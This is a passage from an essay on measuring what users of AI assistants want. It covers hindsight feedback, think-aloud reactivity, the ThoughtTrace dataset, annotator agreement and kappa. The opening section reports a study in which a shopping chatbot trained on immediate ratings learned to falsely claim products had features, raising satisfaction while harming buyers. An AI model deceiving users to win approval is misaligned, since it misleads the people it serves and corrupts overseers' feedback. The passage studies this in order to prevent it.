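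Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two averages. Suppose someone buys a television on a chatbot's advice. Let s be the true state of the world (for example, whether the television has 8K resolution), z the buyer's state of mind after the chat, and θ their preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is how well things can be expected to go for the buyer from there. Then:

- foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from what the buyer believes after the chat
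- hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a separate model of the world

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving the buyer false beliefs, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way unless the world model takes the chatbot's claims as input. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the user's decision before giving feedback.

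They tried it first in simulation, mainly with a shopping chatbot. The customer needed a certain feature and chose among three products, or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. A large language model played both the customer and the judge, and simulated what happened after the purchase.

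When the judge gave feedback immediately, training steadily raised the customer's satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely said that two of the three televisions had it. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

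| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled people and one that mostly didn't, so an evaluator with only those ratings would have judged the two about equally helpful. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with the true score.

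But the participants' wants did not change during the study. The experimenters told them what they needed, and θ is the same in both averages. Hindsight helped because buyers learned a fact about the product, not about themselves. So the study is good evidence that people should see the consequences before they rate an outcome, but it is little evidence of whether they can recall an intent that was still forming.

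By the end, the essay writer also knows more, in their case about what they want now. They have compared several tones, and they may have found words for a preference they couldn't express before, as some of the chatbot users interviewed by Amin and colleagues did. Simonson's argument about experience is also a reason to trust their judgement of drafts they have read.

Users can say afterwards what they wanted earlier only if they had already formed that preference. For example, an essay writer who meant from the start to write about an unpaid loan can say so afterwards, and the evaluator has good reason to believe them if no draft mentioned a loan before they did. But the writer can't recover an earlier preference about tone if they didn't have one.

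### Which label times a later report suits

What users say afterwards is good evidence of what they wanted when they accepted the result. The evaluator should ask straight away, and about the result rather than the assistant. A question like "Which of these two fresh drafts would you rather use?" also avoids relying on users to explain their own taste.

A user's report is also good evidence of a later intent, if the evaluator waits until then to collect it. The shoppers' first ratings were poor evidence of how satisfied they would be once they knew what they had bought. Likewise, the essay writer's enthusiasm on the day is weak evidence of whether they will still be happy a month later with how much the essay reveals.

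A user's later report is weaker evidence of what they wanted during the work. Replaying the conversation can remind an essay writer what the second draft said and how they replied, but they will interpret both knowing how the essay turned out. An outside rater who has read the later turns has a similar problem.

A user's later report is poor evidence of what they wanted when they made the request, for any detail that the drafts could have influenced. When intent is still forming, those are the details in dispute. If the writer says afterwards that they always wanted a restrained tone, the evaluator can't tell whether they remember wanting it or have come to believe they did. A short note written before the first draft, in which the user could mark any detail "undecided", would be better evidence, although writing it might lead some people to settle on a tone sooner.

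## Can users say what they want while they work?

An essay writer who reports their thoughts while working doesn't have to recall them later. They also don't yet know how the essay will turn out, so hindsight can't shape a remark like "this is too stiff" made while reading the first draft. The drawback is reactivity, which means that asking people to report their thoughts can change what they think or do. If reporting leads the writer to settle on a tone sooner, or on a different tone, the evaluator gets an accurate label for an intent the writer would not otherwise have had.

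### Voicing a thought and explaining it

The usual account of when reporting is safe comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. Short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four, which is why they trust only reports of current or very recent thoughts. They distinguish three levels of report by how much extra thinking each requires:

- **Level 1:** The thought is already in words, and the person says it aloud. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might say "315" when they reach that intermediate result.
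- **Level 2:** The thought is in some other form, such as an image, and the person has to put it into words. Someone looking at a sliding-tile puzzle might say "move 7 up".
- **Level 3:** The person has to do more thinking to produce the report, for example by picking out thoughts of a certain kind or working out the reason for an action.

In the strict sense, thinking aloud includes only Levels 1 and 2. Level 1 should change nothing, since the thoughts were already in words. Level 2 may slow people down, but it gives them nothing new to think about, so their thoughts should follow the same course. Level 3 makes people consider something they would otherwise have ignored, which can affect what they do next.

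Ericsson and Simon tested these predictions against earlier experiments. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished the correct letter in each pair, and 20 others worked silently. People in both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those thinking aloud took about 50% longer. In another experiment, people who gave a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs is moved between pegs, needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons. They also did better on a harder version afterwards. A follow-up found the same reduction when people gave the reasons only to themselves, so the benefit seems to come from thinking of reasons rather than saying them.

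*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that tested whether reporting one's thoughts during a task changes performance. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts with people who did the same task without reporting. Plain think-aloud had no detectable effect on performance (r = −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. All kinds of reporting tended to make tasks take longer.

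In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) count 47 of these studies as plain think-aloud and 27 as explanation, and write that explaining accounted for 24% of the variation in performance. This may overstate the effect, because Fox and colleagues give the effect of plain think-aloud as a correlation. If the 24% was originally a correlation of 0.24, explaining would account for only about 6% of the variation.

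Even plain think-aloud can affect performance. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, found that it made people worse at insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly, but not at other problems. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a reasoning test by an average of 11 IQ points but did not affect younger adults' scores. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes while dealing with interruptions, and those thinking aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions.

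### Why the safety record may not carry over to tastes

The meta-analysis is good evidence that thinking aloud rarely changes how well people solve problems. But those problems had correct answers, unlike the essay writer's choice of tone. If thinking aloud moved the writer from a restrained tone to a wry one and the essay was equally good, a measure of performance wouldn't detect the change.

Experiments on explaining preferences are closer to the essay case, and their results are less reassuring. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students evaluate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. The difference suggests that looking for reasons changed what the students said they preferred, even though experts needn't be right about which jam a student should like. One possible cause, which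 Hertzum and Holmegaard describe, is that people switch from looking for the best option to looking for the one with the best reasons. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that such changes can do harm because people often form satisfactory preferences on their own.

Suppose an evaluator asks the essay writer why they dislike the second draft. The writer might say "too emotional" because that is the easiest fault to name, and then ask the assistant for less emotion. The third draft would then be written to meet a requirement that the evaluator's question helped create.

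Hertzum and Holmegaard point out that Ericsson and Simon, in a later book, also explicitly excluded feelings from what they meant by a thought. Yet the essay writer's first reaction is mostly a feeling that the draft isn't right. Saying "hmm, no" aloud is probably harmless, but turning that feeling into a condition an evaluator can score takes the kind of extra thinking that Level 3 describes.

### Reports during the work or just after it

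Usability researchers, who watch people use a product to find its faults, have compared two ways of collecting users' thoughts. In concurrent think-aloud, users say what they are thinking while they work. In retrospective think-aloud, they describe their thoughts afterwards.

The main review is Hertzum's *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (2024). According to a summary in UX Toolkit's *Thinking Aloud Method*, it combined 29 studies and found that users spontaneously mentioned problems more often when they thought aloud while working (the concurrent method), but gave more explanations and design recommendations when they did so afterward (the retrospective method). *Rethinking Thinking Aloud*, which tested a library website, also found that the concurrent method uncovered more problems than the retrospective one, and about as many as a hybrid of the two.

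For an evaluator of the essay task, this favours concurrent reports. A remark like "this bit is too much" shows what the writer objected to and when. Retrospective reports offer more explanations, but Nisbett and Wilson's stockings demonstration suggests that people are worst at giving those.

Usability testers often ask users for explanations during the work. *Talking About Thinking Aloud* describes interactive think-aloud, in which a moderator questions people as they use the product. It has become the most popular approach, although it is known to affect behaviour. Testers can reasonably accept this effect because they want to find faults in the product, and the extra comments help. Someone labelling intent has less reason to accept it, because the questions may change the intent being labelled.

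Ericsson and Simon's advice on wording applies here too. A yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weak evidence that someone did, because they could say yes without remembering anything. It is better evidence if they name X when asked whether they used any subgoals, and better still if they mention X unprompted while describing what they did. By the same reasoning, "I wish it held back a bit", said while reading a draft, is better evidence than a yes to "Would you like it more restrained?".

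### Automating the work

Think-aloud studies have usually been small because somebody has to transcribe and code every recording. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether participants were talking enough and prompted the quiet ones. One model transcribed the recordings, and another converted each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had tried.

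Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, averaging a little over 8 hours each. At that rate, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74. Agreement between the models and the human coders was somewhat lower than agreement between the humans, although the ranges overlapped a good deal. Collecting usable speech was harder to automate, and Wurgaft and colleagues dropped 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the game.

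A comparison group of 60 people who were not told to speak solved 53% of the problems. People thinking aloud solved 49% of the same problems and took about seven seconds longer on each. The difference in problems solved fell just short of statistical significance.

Coding intent would be harder than coding arithmetic. "Six times four" has one meaning, and software can check the result. When the essay writer says "maybe less of that", a coder has to decide what "that" refers to and whether the writer has ruled it out or is only wondering.

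If a model wrote the thoughts as well, evaluators would not need participants. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether a model could do this, using 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice student and produce the next remark. Its remarks were longer and more coherent than the students', and they followed much more closely from the previous remark. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a multi-step solution.

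Giving the model more information about the problem and the student's earlier steps made its remarks even more unnaturally coherent and led it to overestimate the students even more. GPT-4.1 put their average chance of getting the next step right at 69% without the extra information and 83% with it. The students succeeded about 36% of the time.

Borchers and colleagues used a deliberately simple prompt and no special training, so a newer model or one trained on real think-alouds might do better. But over-coherence is an especially serious fault when studying intent that is still forming. An over-coherent simulated essay writer might say in the first turn that they want a restrained but revealing essay, when a real writer might say "not sure, something different". The evaluator would then be using a clear target that no real user had supplied.

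### ThoughtTrace

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the first large dataset of conversations with AI assistants in which users also reported what they were thinking. The dataset contains 10,174 thoughts from 1,058 people across 2,155 conversations.

Jin and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. After a tutorial and a short quiz, each person chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or solving a problem, and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 language models, without knowing which. Participants could click a button under each of their own messages to add their reasons for sending it, and a button under each of the assistant's replies to add their reactions, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The assistant never saw these notes. After each task, participants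 described what they had done and what they expected from the assistant.

GPT-5.4 then sorted each note into one of seven types of reason or five types of reaction:

| Note | Type | What the user expresses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Task motivation and goal | Why they started the task | 36.9% |
| Reason | Task continuation | A wish to refine or extend the current task | 21.4% |
| Reason | Context and constraints | Circumstances or limits the answer must respect | 13.1% |
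| Reason | Content expectation | What the answer should contain | 11.5% |
| Reason | Style expectation | How the answer should look or sound | 5.0% |
| Reason | Task reorientation, or social and other | A change of aim, or a greeting or aside | 12.1% together |
| Reaction | Explicit affirmation | Clear satisfaction | 72.2% |
| Reaction | Content relevance | Dissatisfaction with what is included or missing | 11.9% |
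| Reaction | Presentation style | Dissatisfaction with tone, wording or structure | 6.4% |
| Reaction | Scope fit | Dissatisfaction with length or breadth | 6.1% |
| Reaction | Partial satisfaction | Approval with a request for a small change | 3.4% |

Many notes contain information that the messages leave out. GPT-5.4 rated how well each message conveyed the related thoughts, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average score was 3.22 for the user's reason for sending the message and 2.00 for their reaction to the previous reply.

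For example, one user asked for a three-day gym routine and got a long answer with unrequested advice on nutrition and cardio. Privately, the user complained that they had only wanted the routine. In their next message, they asked for a five-day diet and showed no annoyance. An evaluator reading the transcript would probably conclude that the nutrition advice was welcome.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, three leading models at the time, could infer the notes. The models saw the conversation up to the relevant point. When inferring a reaction, they also saw the user's next message if there was one. Another model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real note, where 2 means a vague connection and 3 means the guess captured part of the note but not its core. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

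They then looked for dissatisfaction in the same set of conversations, and found 1,000 usable cases in the notes but only 450 in the messages. These are counts of training examples rather than of unhappy moments, because Jin and colleagues dropped notes and messages shorter than six words. The two searches also differed. The reaction box explicitly invited complaints, while GPT-5.4 had to judge from the user's follow-up message whether they were dissatisfied. The gap is still good reason to think that people often keep complaints to themselves, even if 1,000 to 450 isn't an exact measure of how often. (Evaluators can also look for dissatisfaction in what users do.)

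In a further test, models used the notes to help predict each user's next message. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the real message, their average score rose from 21.6 to 30.6. This suggests that the notes contain information about what users went on to do, as a valid label should. But Jin and colleagues used only notes that a model had rated as informative. People could also add notes at any time, so some may have written about a reply after sending the message that the models had to predict. Jin and colleagues don't mention excluding these late notes, although every note has a timestamp.

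### How far the notes can serve as ground truth

Language models did all this sorting and scoring, and Jin and colleagues report no systematic check of the scores against human judges. They did use one model to make each guess and another to judge it, which reduces the risk of a model scoring its own guesses too highly. But it is hard to know how low 2.93 is without a human score for comparison, such as the score a friend of the user would get.

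A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model misunderstood what the user wanted. One user was struggling to fit university, work and hobbies into the day, and told the assistant that people at home kept interrupting with requests for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the user wanted advice on handling interruptions to protect their time. In their own note, the user wrote that they felt close to a solution, had remembered another big problem, and wanted to share it "for better personalization". The guess scored 1 out of 5, but an evaluator would learn more from it than from the note about what a good reply would contain.

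Another user asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, then mentioned having no microwave. GPT-5.4 guessed that the user was partly dissatisfied with the first suggestion, but the user wrote in a private note that they were delighted by how detailed it was. This guess also scored 1. It correctly included that the next suggestion had to work without a microwave, which the note didn't mention. People's reasons and reactions can reveal the conditions an outcome has to meet, but they can also be about something else.

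The procedure also differs from think-aloud in ways that make reactivity more likely. Asking people why they sent a message or why a reply satisfied them is close to Level 3. The tutorial also told participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts, which gave them a reason to have presentable ones. "I need a budget plan because I'm moving in June" looks like a better note than "just seeing what it comes up with", though the second may be more accurate.

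Jin and colleagues concede that reporting thoughts may change the interaction. They write that people who expect to annotate their thoughts might polarize their preferences or adopt "cleaner intentions", because clear states of mind are easier to put into words. They therefore describe the notes as reported thoughts, not thoughts as they occurred. The size of the effect is unknown because they asked every participant to write notes. An evaluator could estimate it by randomly assigning some people to chat without notes, then comparing how many turns each group took and which of several fresh drafts they preferred.

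The notes also have gaps. The dataset has 17,058 messages, counting both sides of the conversations, and 10,174 notes, so at least 40% of the messages have no note. A missing note could mean that the user had nothing to add, was in a hurry, or, most importantly for a still-forming intent, had a vague feeling that they couldn't put into words.

None of the twelve categories covers indecision, and GPT-5.4 had to put each note into exactly one category. A note like "I don't know what I want yet" would have to go under task motivation or some other heading, so the table can't show how often people's intents were unsettled. Searching the original notes for expressions of doubt might show this.

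A user's report of doubt can be a good label. Suppose the essay writer reads the second draft and says, "Too emotional for me, but I don't know what I want instead." The evaluator can mark the emotional draft wrong and leave a wry one unlabelled, because the writer hasn't settled on the right tone yet. If the evaluator presses for an answer, the writer may well name a tone, and may then start wanting it.

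## Can someone else tell what a user wanted?

Evaluators often have a transcript but no way to reach the user, so they use third-party annotators, human or machine, to label what the user wanted or how satisfied the user was. Annotators can label any log, even years later, without affecting how the user behaved.

The method depends on the record showing the user's intent. But users may leave no sign of a condition, like the essay writer's unpaid loan, or a sign that is hard to interpret, like "not sure, something different".

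### What a search query reveals

It is hard to tell what a search engine user wanted, because the record may be only a few words long. Xie, He and colleagues (2017), in *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines*, collected 211 people's descriptions of their most recent image search, including why they made it. They also took 475 sessions from the logs of Sogou, a Chinese search engine. Three graduate students sorted both sets by whether the person wanted to learn something, to get an image for later use, or to be entertained. Their agreement was 0.673 for the descriptions but only 0.375 for the logs, measured by kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

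When labeling the logs, the students saw the queries but not the clicks. The categories depended partly on whether the person needed to download an image, which a query like "New Ferrari 458" doesn't show. The students put 66% of the described searches under getting an image, but only 39% of the logged ones. The two sets came from different people, so the difference may be real, but the students may also have missed plans that the queries didn't mention. Longer sessions didn't clearly help, since kappa was about the same for sessions with one query (0.42) as for those with more than five (0.41).

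Annotators still disagree when they can see more of what a user did. *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For* (Yu, Limock and Dietze, 2022) used logs that included clicks and were grouped into "missions", each containing all the queries a person made for the same need, sometimes over several days. Two annotators labelled each of 1,378 missions as informational (finding something out), navigational (reaching a particular website), transactional (doing something online, such as buying a ticket) or ambiguous. Someone who types "Elbphilharmonie", a concert hall in Hamburg, might want any of the first three. The annotators agreed on a label other than "ambiguous" for 913 missions (66%), and Yu and colleagues dropped the other 465 from the ground truth.

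Dropping disputed cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier and less representative. The most accurate program Yu and colleagues trained labeled 69% of the 913 missions correctly, compared with 50% for calling every mission informational. Neither figure covers the third of missions that people found hard to label. Dropping cases also changed the mix of types, since only 46% of the missions that at least one annotator called transactional were kept, compared with just over 60% for each of the other two types.

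This is a particular problem when intent is still forming. Annotators will probably disagree about the log of someone who hasn't decided whether to buy a concert ticket or just read about the hall. If evaluators remove such cases, the scores won't reflect whether an assistant handles undecided users well or guesses confidently on their behalf.

Even when annotators agree, they may be wrong about what the user wanted. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013) checked this in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* by asking the searchers themselves. Eleven academics installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google queries, and labelled 605 of them by answering seven questions about each. Four of the researchers, acting as outsiders, then filled in the same form, with at least two of them labelling each query.

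| Question about the query | Kappa between outsiders | Kappa between outsiders and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result depend on a place? | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| What is the topic? | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Does the result depend on a time or date? | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Should the result be text, an image, a video or a map? | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Is the query informational, navigational or transactional? | 0.29 | 0.09 |
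| Does the searcher want one specific fact or general information? | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| How much does the trustworthiness of the source matter? | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On the question about time, the outsiders agreed with each other moderately well, but their agreement with the searcher was not far above chance. The time labels were worse than the labels for the form of the result, but an evaluator who saw only the middle column would have thought they were better.

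An earlier paper on the same queries, *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012), suggests why outsiders struggled. Only 2 of the 90 queries that their searchers called highly time-sensitive contained a word related to time, and none of the 33 queries from people who wanted images contained a word like "image" or "picture".

The question about specific facts comes closest to measuring how settled the searcher's intent was, and the outsiders' answers to it were almost at chance. Of the 331 queries whose searchers wanted something highly specific, 187 were only one or two words long, so a short query isn't a reliable sign that someone is only exploring.

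Eleven academics are a small and unusual sample, and some of the disagreement may come from people using the rating scales differently. Searchers labelled their queries up to 48 hours after making them, and they may not be good at this kind of labelling even without that delay. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012) tried having crowd workers label strangers' queries and having searchers label a query they had just entered. Neither gave satisfying results, apparently because people in both groups didn't understand the categories despite detailed instructions.

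### Annotators who talk until they agree

A conversation gives annotators much more to read than a query does. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this is enough. The researchers recruited 51 users at a university, who brought their own questions, and 25 people who acted as an AI search system by looking things up and replying. Over 45 days, this produced 1,131 usable dialogues. After each one, the user rated their satisfaction with every reply and with the whole dialogue, from 0 to 4.

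These ratings measure how satisfied users were, not what they wanted. But someone who misjudges a user's satisfaction may well have missed a condition the user cared about.

Nine outside annotators, working in groups of three, then read the dialogues and gave their own ratings, trying to put themselves in the user's place. They often disagreed, so Chu and colleagues had them revise the disputed ratings in stages. First, they told the annotators in each group that they disagreed and asked them to look again. Next, they showed each annotator the other two's original ratings. They then had the three discuss the whole-dialogue ratings to try to reach a consensus. As an alternative to the discussion, a senior annotator (one of the researchers) read everyone's written reasons and decided alone.

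The table shows the results for whole dialogues. The last column treats 3 (satisfied) and 4 (highly satisfied) as the same rating, because people often confused them.

| Stage | Kappa among annotators | Matched the user's exact rating | Matched, with 3 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| After learning that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| After seeing each other's ratings | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
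| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |
| Senior annotator decides | n/a | 38% | 66% |

The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, rose from worse than chance to almost perfect, but their match with the user's exact rating rose only from 33% to 35%.

The percentages probably make outsiders look worse than they were across the whole dataset. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 159, which suggests that they cover only a difficult subset of the 1,131 dialogues. In a separate analysis of the original ratings, Chu and colleagues found that when all three annotators gave the same rating, the user had also given that rating 62% of the time. This rose to 91% when ratings of 3 and 4 were treated as the same.

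When two annotators agreed and one differed, the user sided with the pair in 48% of dialogues, with the lone annotator in 37%, and with neither in 15%. The lone annotator's share is similar, at 36%, if ratings are reduced to satisfied (3 or 4) or not satisfied, but it drops to 22% if only 3 and 4 are merged. Majority voting is still the better choice, but it will discard the user's own view in a substantial share of split cases, about a third according to Chu and colleagues.

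People also differ in how generously they rate, so Chu and colleagues checked whether annotators could tell which of two dialogues the same user had rated higher. Discussion did not help with this either. Depending on how the researchers combined the three annotators' answers, accuracy was 71% or 77% before discussion and 71% or 72% after.

Chu and colleagues examined 33 dialogues where the user's and the annotators' satisfaction ratings were at least two points apart. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied. Eight of those users thought the replies were too short to be useful, three thought they were too long, and two complained that they came too slowly. One wanted more clarifying questions to narrow down what they were looking for. Another eight gave no reason. The annotators could see how long a reply was but not how much patience the user had for it.

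One test used a simple formula to predict which of two dialogues a user had preferred. The formula was right 86% of the time when it used the user's own ratings of individual replies, but only 65% of the time when it used the annotators' ratings of the same replies.

### One impression behind many ratings

Asking annotators about specific qualities instead of overall satisfaction might produce better labels. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowd workers rate 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers took the viewpoint of the person looking for a film and scored 18 qualities, such as accuracy, novelty and rapport. Removing careless workers left 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per conversation.

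A single worker's rating was not very informative. Even for accuracy and satisfaction, the most reliable qualities, differences between conversations explained only about 30% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from how strict each worker was and from noise. Averaging five workers raised the figure to 69%. For rapport, it reached only 47%, and for how human the recommender seemed, 41%. (All the recommenders were in fact human, so there may have been little difference to detect.)

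Workers also didn't separate the qualities well. Their scores for satisfaction, trust, and willingness to reuse the system and to buy rose and fell together, as if they had answered every question from one overall impression. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect. If it carries over to the essay, an annotator who scores a draft's tone, length and honesty may be giving the same opinion three times. An evaluator needs separate judgments to know which condition the draft failed.

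However, the study had no ratings from the original film-seekers. People who like a recommendation may actually trust the recommender more and be more willing to buy, so some of the overlap could be accurate.

Outsiders can also agree because they are missing the same information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for a simulated user, played by a language model that has a full description of what the user needs. Two human annotators rated 990 of the agents' outputs without seeing the original task. Their ratings agreed more with those of another model that also judged from outside than with the simulated user's. Yet the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful outputs from failed ones. Someone who chose between the two judges by their agreement with the human annotators would have picked the less accurate one.

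Predicting which of two assistants a user would prefer is also hard. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the one the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed on only 47% of the pairs (kappa 0.19).

### Emotions as an analogue

Research on emotion has compared outsiders' readings with people's own in more detail. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 Americans submitted 729 of their own social media posts and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the people matched the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

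Agreement with the authors' own labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Li and colleagues also used a score from 0 to 1 that combined the share of the author's emotions found with the share of guesses that were right. Annotators who resembled the author averaged 0.32, those who didn't averaged 0.28, and the models averaged 0.40. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

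Outsiders did best when authors stated the emotion outright, with words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with posts like "Introducing Toki! :) He's a ringneck dove", which its author labelled with love, excitement and optimism. They also tended to see emotion in posts that the author labelled neutral.

This is only an analogy, because an emotion isn't a condition that an outcome has to meet. In one way, emotions should be easier to label than a still-forming intent, since the author had presumably felt something by the time they posted. The models were also from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. But in ThoughtTrace, leading models from 2026 only partly recovered what users had privately written about their conversations.

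### Showing annotators the user's next message

Annotators can learn a lot about what a user wanted from the user's reaction. For example, a user asks for a film that is light but thought-provoking, like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and the assistant suggests *The Matrix*. The user replies that it isn't what they had in mind and asks for films by Christopher Nolan. Without that reply, an annotator might think *The Matrix* was a reasonable answer.

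Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, measured how much such replies affect ratings. They took 100 film recommendations from the collection of conversations that Müller and colleagues used. Some crowd workers saw only the request and the recommendation, while others also saw the user's next message. The median usefulness score was 70 out of 100 without the message and 56 with it. The median relevance scores were 71 and 65, and the difference in average relevance scores was not statistically significant.

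Whether the user's reply biases annotators or informs them depends on what the label is supposed to describe. If a user replies "I have already watched that", the annotator learns a fact that was true before the assistant responded. The recommendation was never going to be useful, so a lower score is more accurate whichever point in the conversation the label describes.

The request for Nolan's films is harder to interpret. The user had mentioned *Inception*, which Nolan directed, so perhaps they wanted his work all along. Or perhaps they thought of him only after seeing *The Matrix* suggested and realizing it was wrong. An annotator who assumes they wanted Nolan from the start shows the hindsight bias found in Fischhoff's experiments, applied to someone else's earlier wishes. "A Nolan film" is still a correct label for what the user wanted after seeing the suggestion, but the annotator needed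 the next message to know that.

Some of the effects on relevance look more like bias. Siro and colleagues defined relevance as how well the response addressed the request, and the user's reaction can't change whether a film fitted the words of the request. Yet some workers gave films that didn't fit high scores because the user accepted them, and gave films that did fit low scores because the user disliked something about them.

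Siro and colleagues also compared the workers' scores with two experts' ratings of how satisfied the user was. When workers saw the user's next message, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for usefulness but fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for relevance. This is consistent with the idea that the message helps annotators judge the user's reaction but distracts them when they judge how well the response fits the request. But the experts were outsiders too, so we can't tell from this study which scores were closer to what users thought.

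The message also didn't increase agreement among the workers overall. Kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.57 for relevance and barely changed for usefulness. The message did help in some cases where workers had disagreed, such as when the request was vague or combined several wishes, or when workers didn't know the film.

An evaluator could get both kinds of label by having one group of annotators judge each reply from only the conversation up to that point, and another group judge it by how the user then responded. If a single group reads the whole conversation first, as Chu and colleagues' annotators did, they may fault the essay's formal first draft for lacking restraint the user had not yet asked for.

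### What outsiders judge well and badly

Outsiders are fairly good at recognizing the broad type of request a user is making. In *Asking Grok* (2026), two research assistants sorted 500 messages sent to Grok, the AI model on the social network X, into nine types, such as checking a claim, asking for information or making a joke. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.67. They didn't have the senders' own labels to compare with, but people who want a claim checked usually say so. Verberne and colleagues' outsiders also agreed best with the searchers on a query's topic and on whether it concerned a particular place.

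Annotators should also be able to check conditions the user has stated, such as a holiday budget. Their labels are therefore better at showing that an output failed than that it succeeded, because an output can meet every stated condition and still break one the user never mentioned.

Outsiders are much worse at judging things that depend on the individual, such as how long a reply the user will tolerate or whether the user is quietly annoyed. Outsiders also have trouble telling how settled the user's intent is. The searchers' short queries looked the same whether the searchers wanted one fact or were browsing.

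Sometimes a user has hardly any intent to find. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a 2026 analysis of real chatbot conversations, used a language model to label whether users had completed their task. On a sample chosen to include enough of the rarer labels, two human annotators agreed with the model only 52% and 39% of the time. Conversations labelled "incomplete" often got that label because the user had no concrete task and had, for example, typed only "Hi".

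Yu and colleagues' annotators had one label, "ambiguous", for every mission whose intent they couldn't infer. It would be more useful to have separate labels for "the user seems to have a preference, but I can't tell what it is" and "the user seems not to have decided". Annotators would often be unsure which to choose, but a message like "I can't decide between these two" is good evidence that the user is undecided.

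## What does agreement between labellers show?

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sessions with a writing assistant and label each user as "decided" or "undecided" about tone. An evaluator who can't reach the users can at least check how often the two annotators agree. High agreement is evidence that the labels are reliable, but much weaker evidence that they are valid.

### Kappa, worked through

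Suppose the annotators' labels came out like this:

| | Second annotator: decided | Second annotator: undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: decided | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First annotator: undecided | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 sessions, so the observed agreement is 0.70. But each of them calls 75% of users decided, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Both would pick "decided" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of sessions and "undecided" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which makes the chance agreement 0.625. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

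κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

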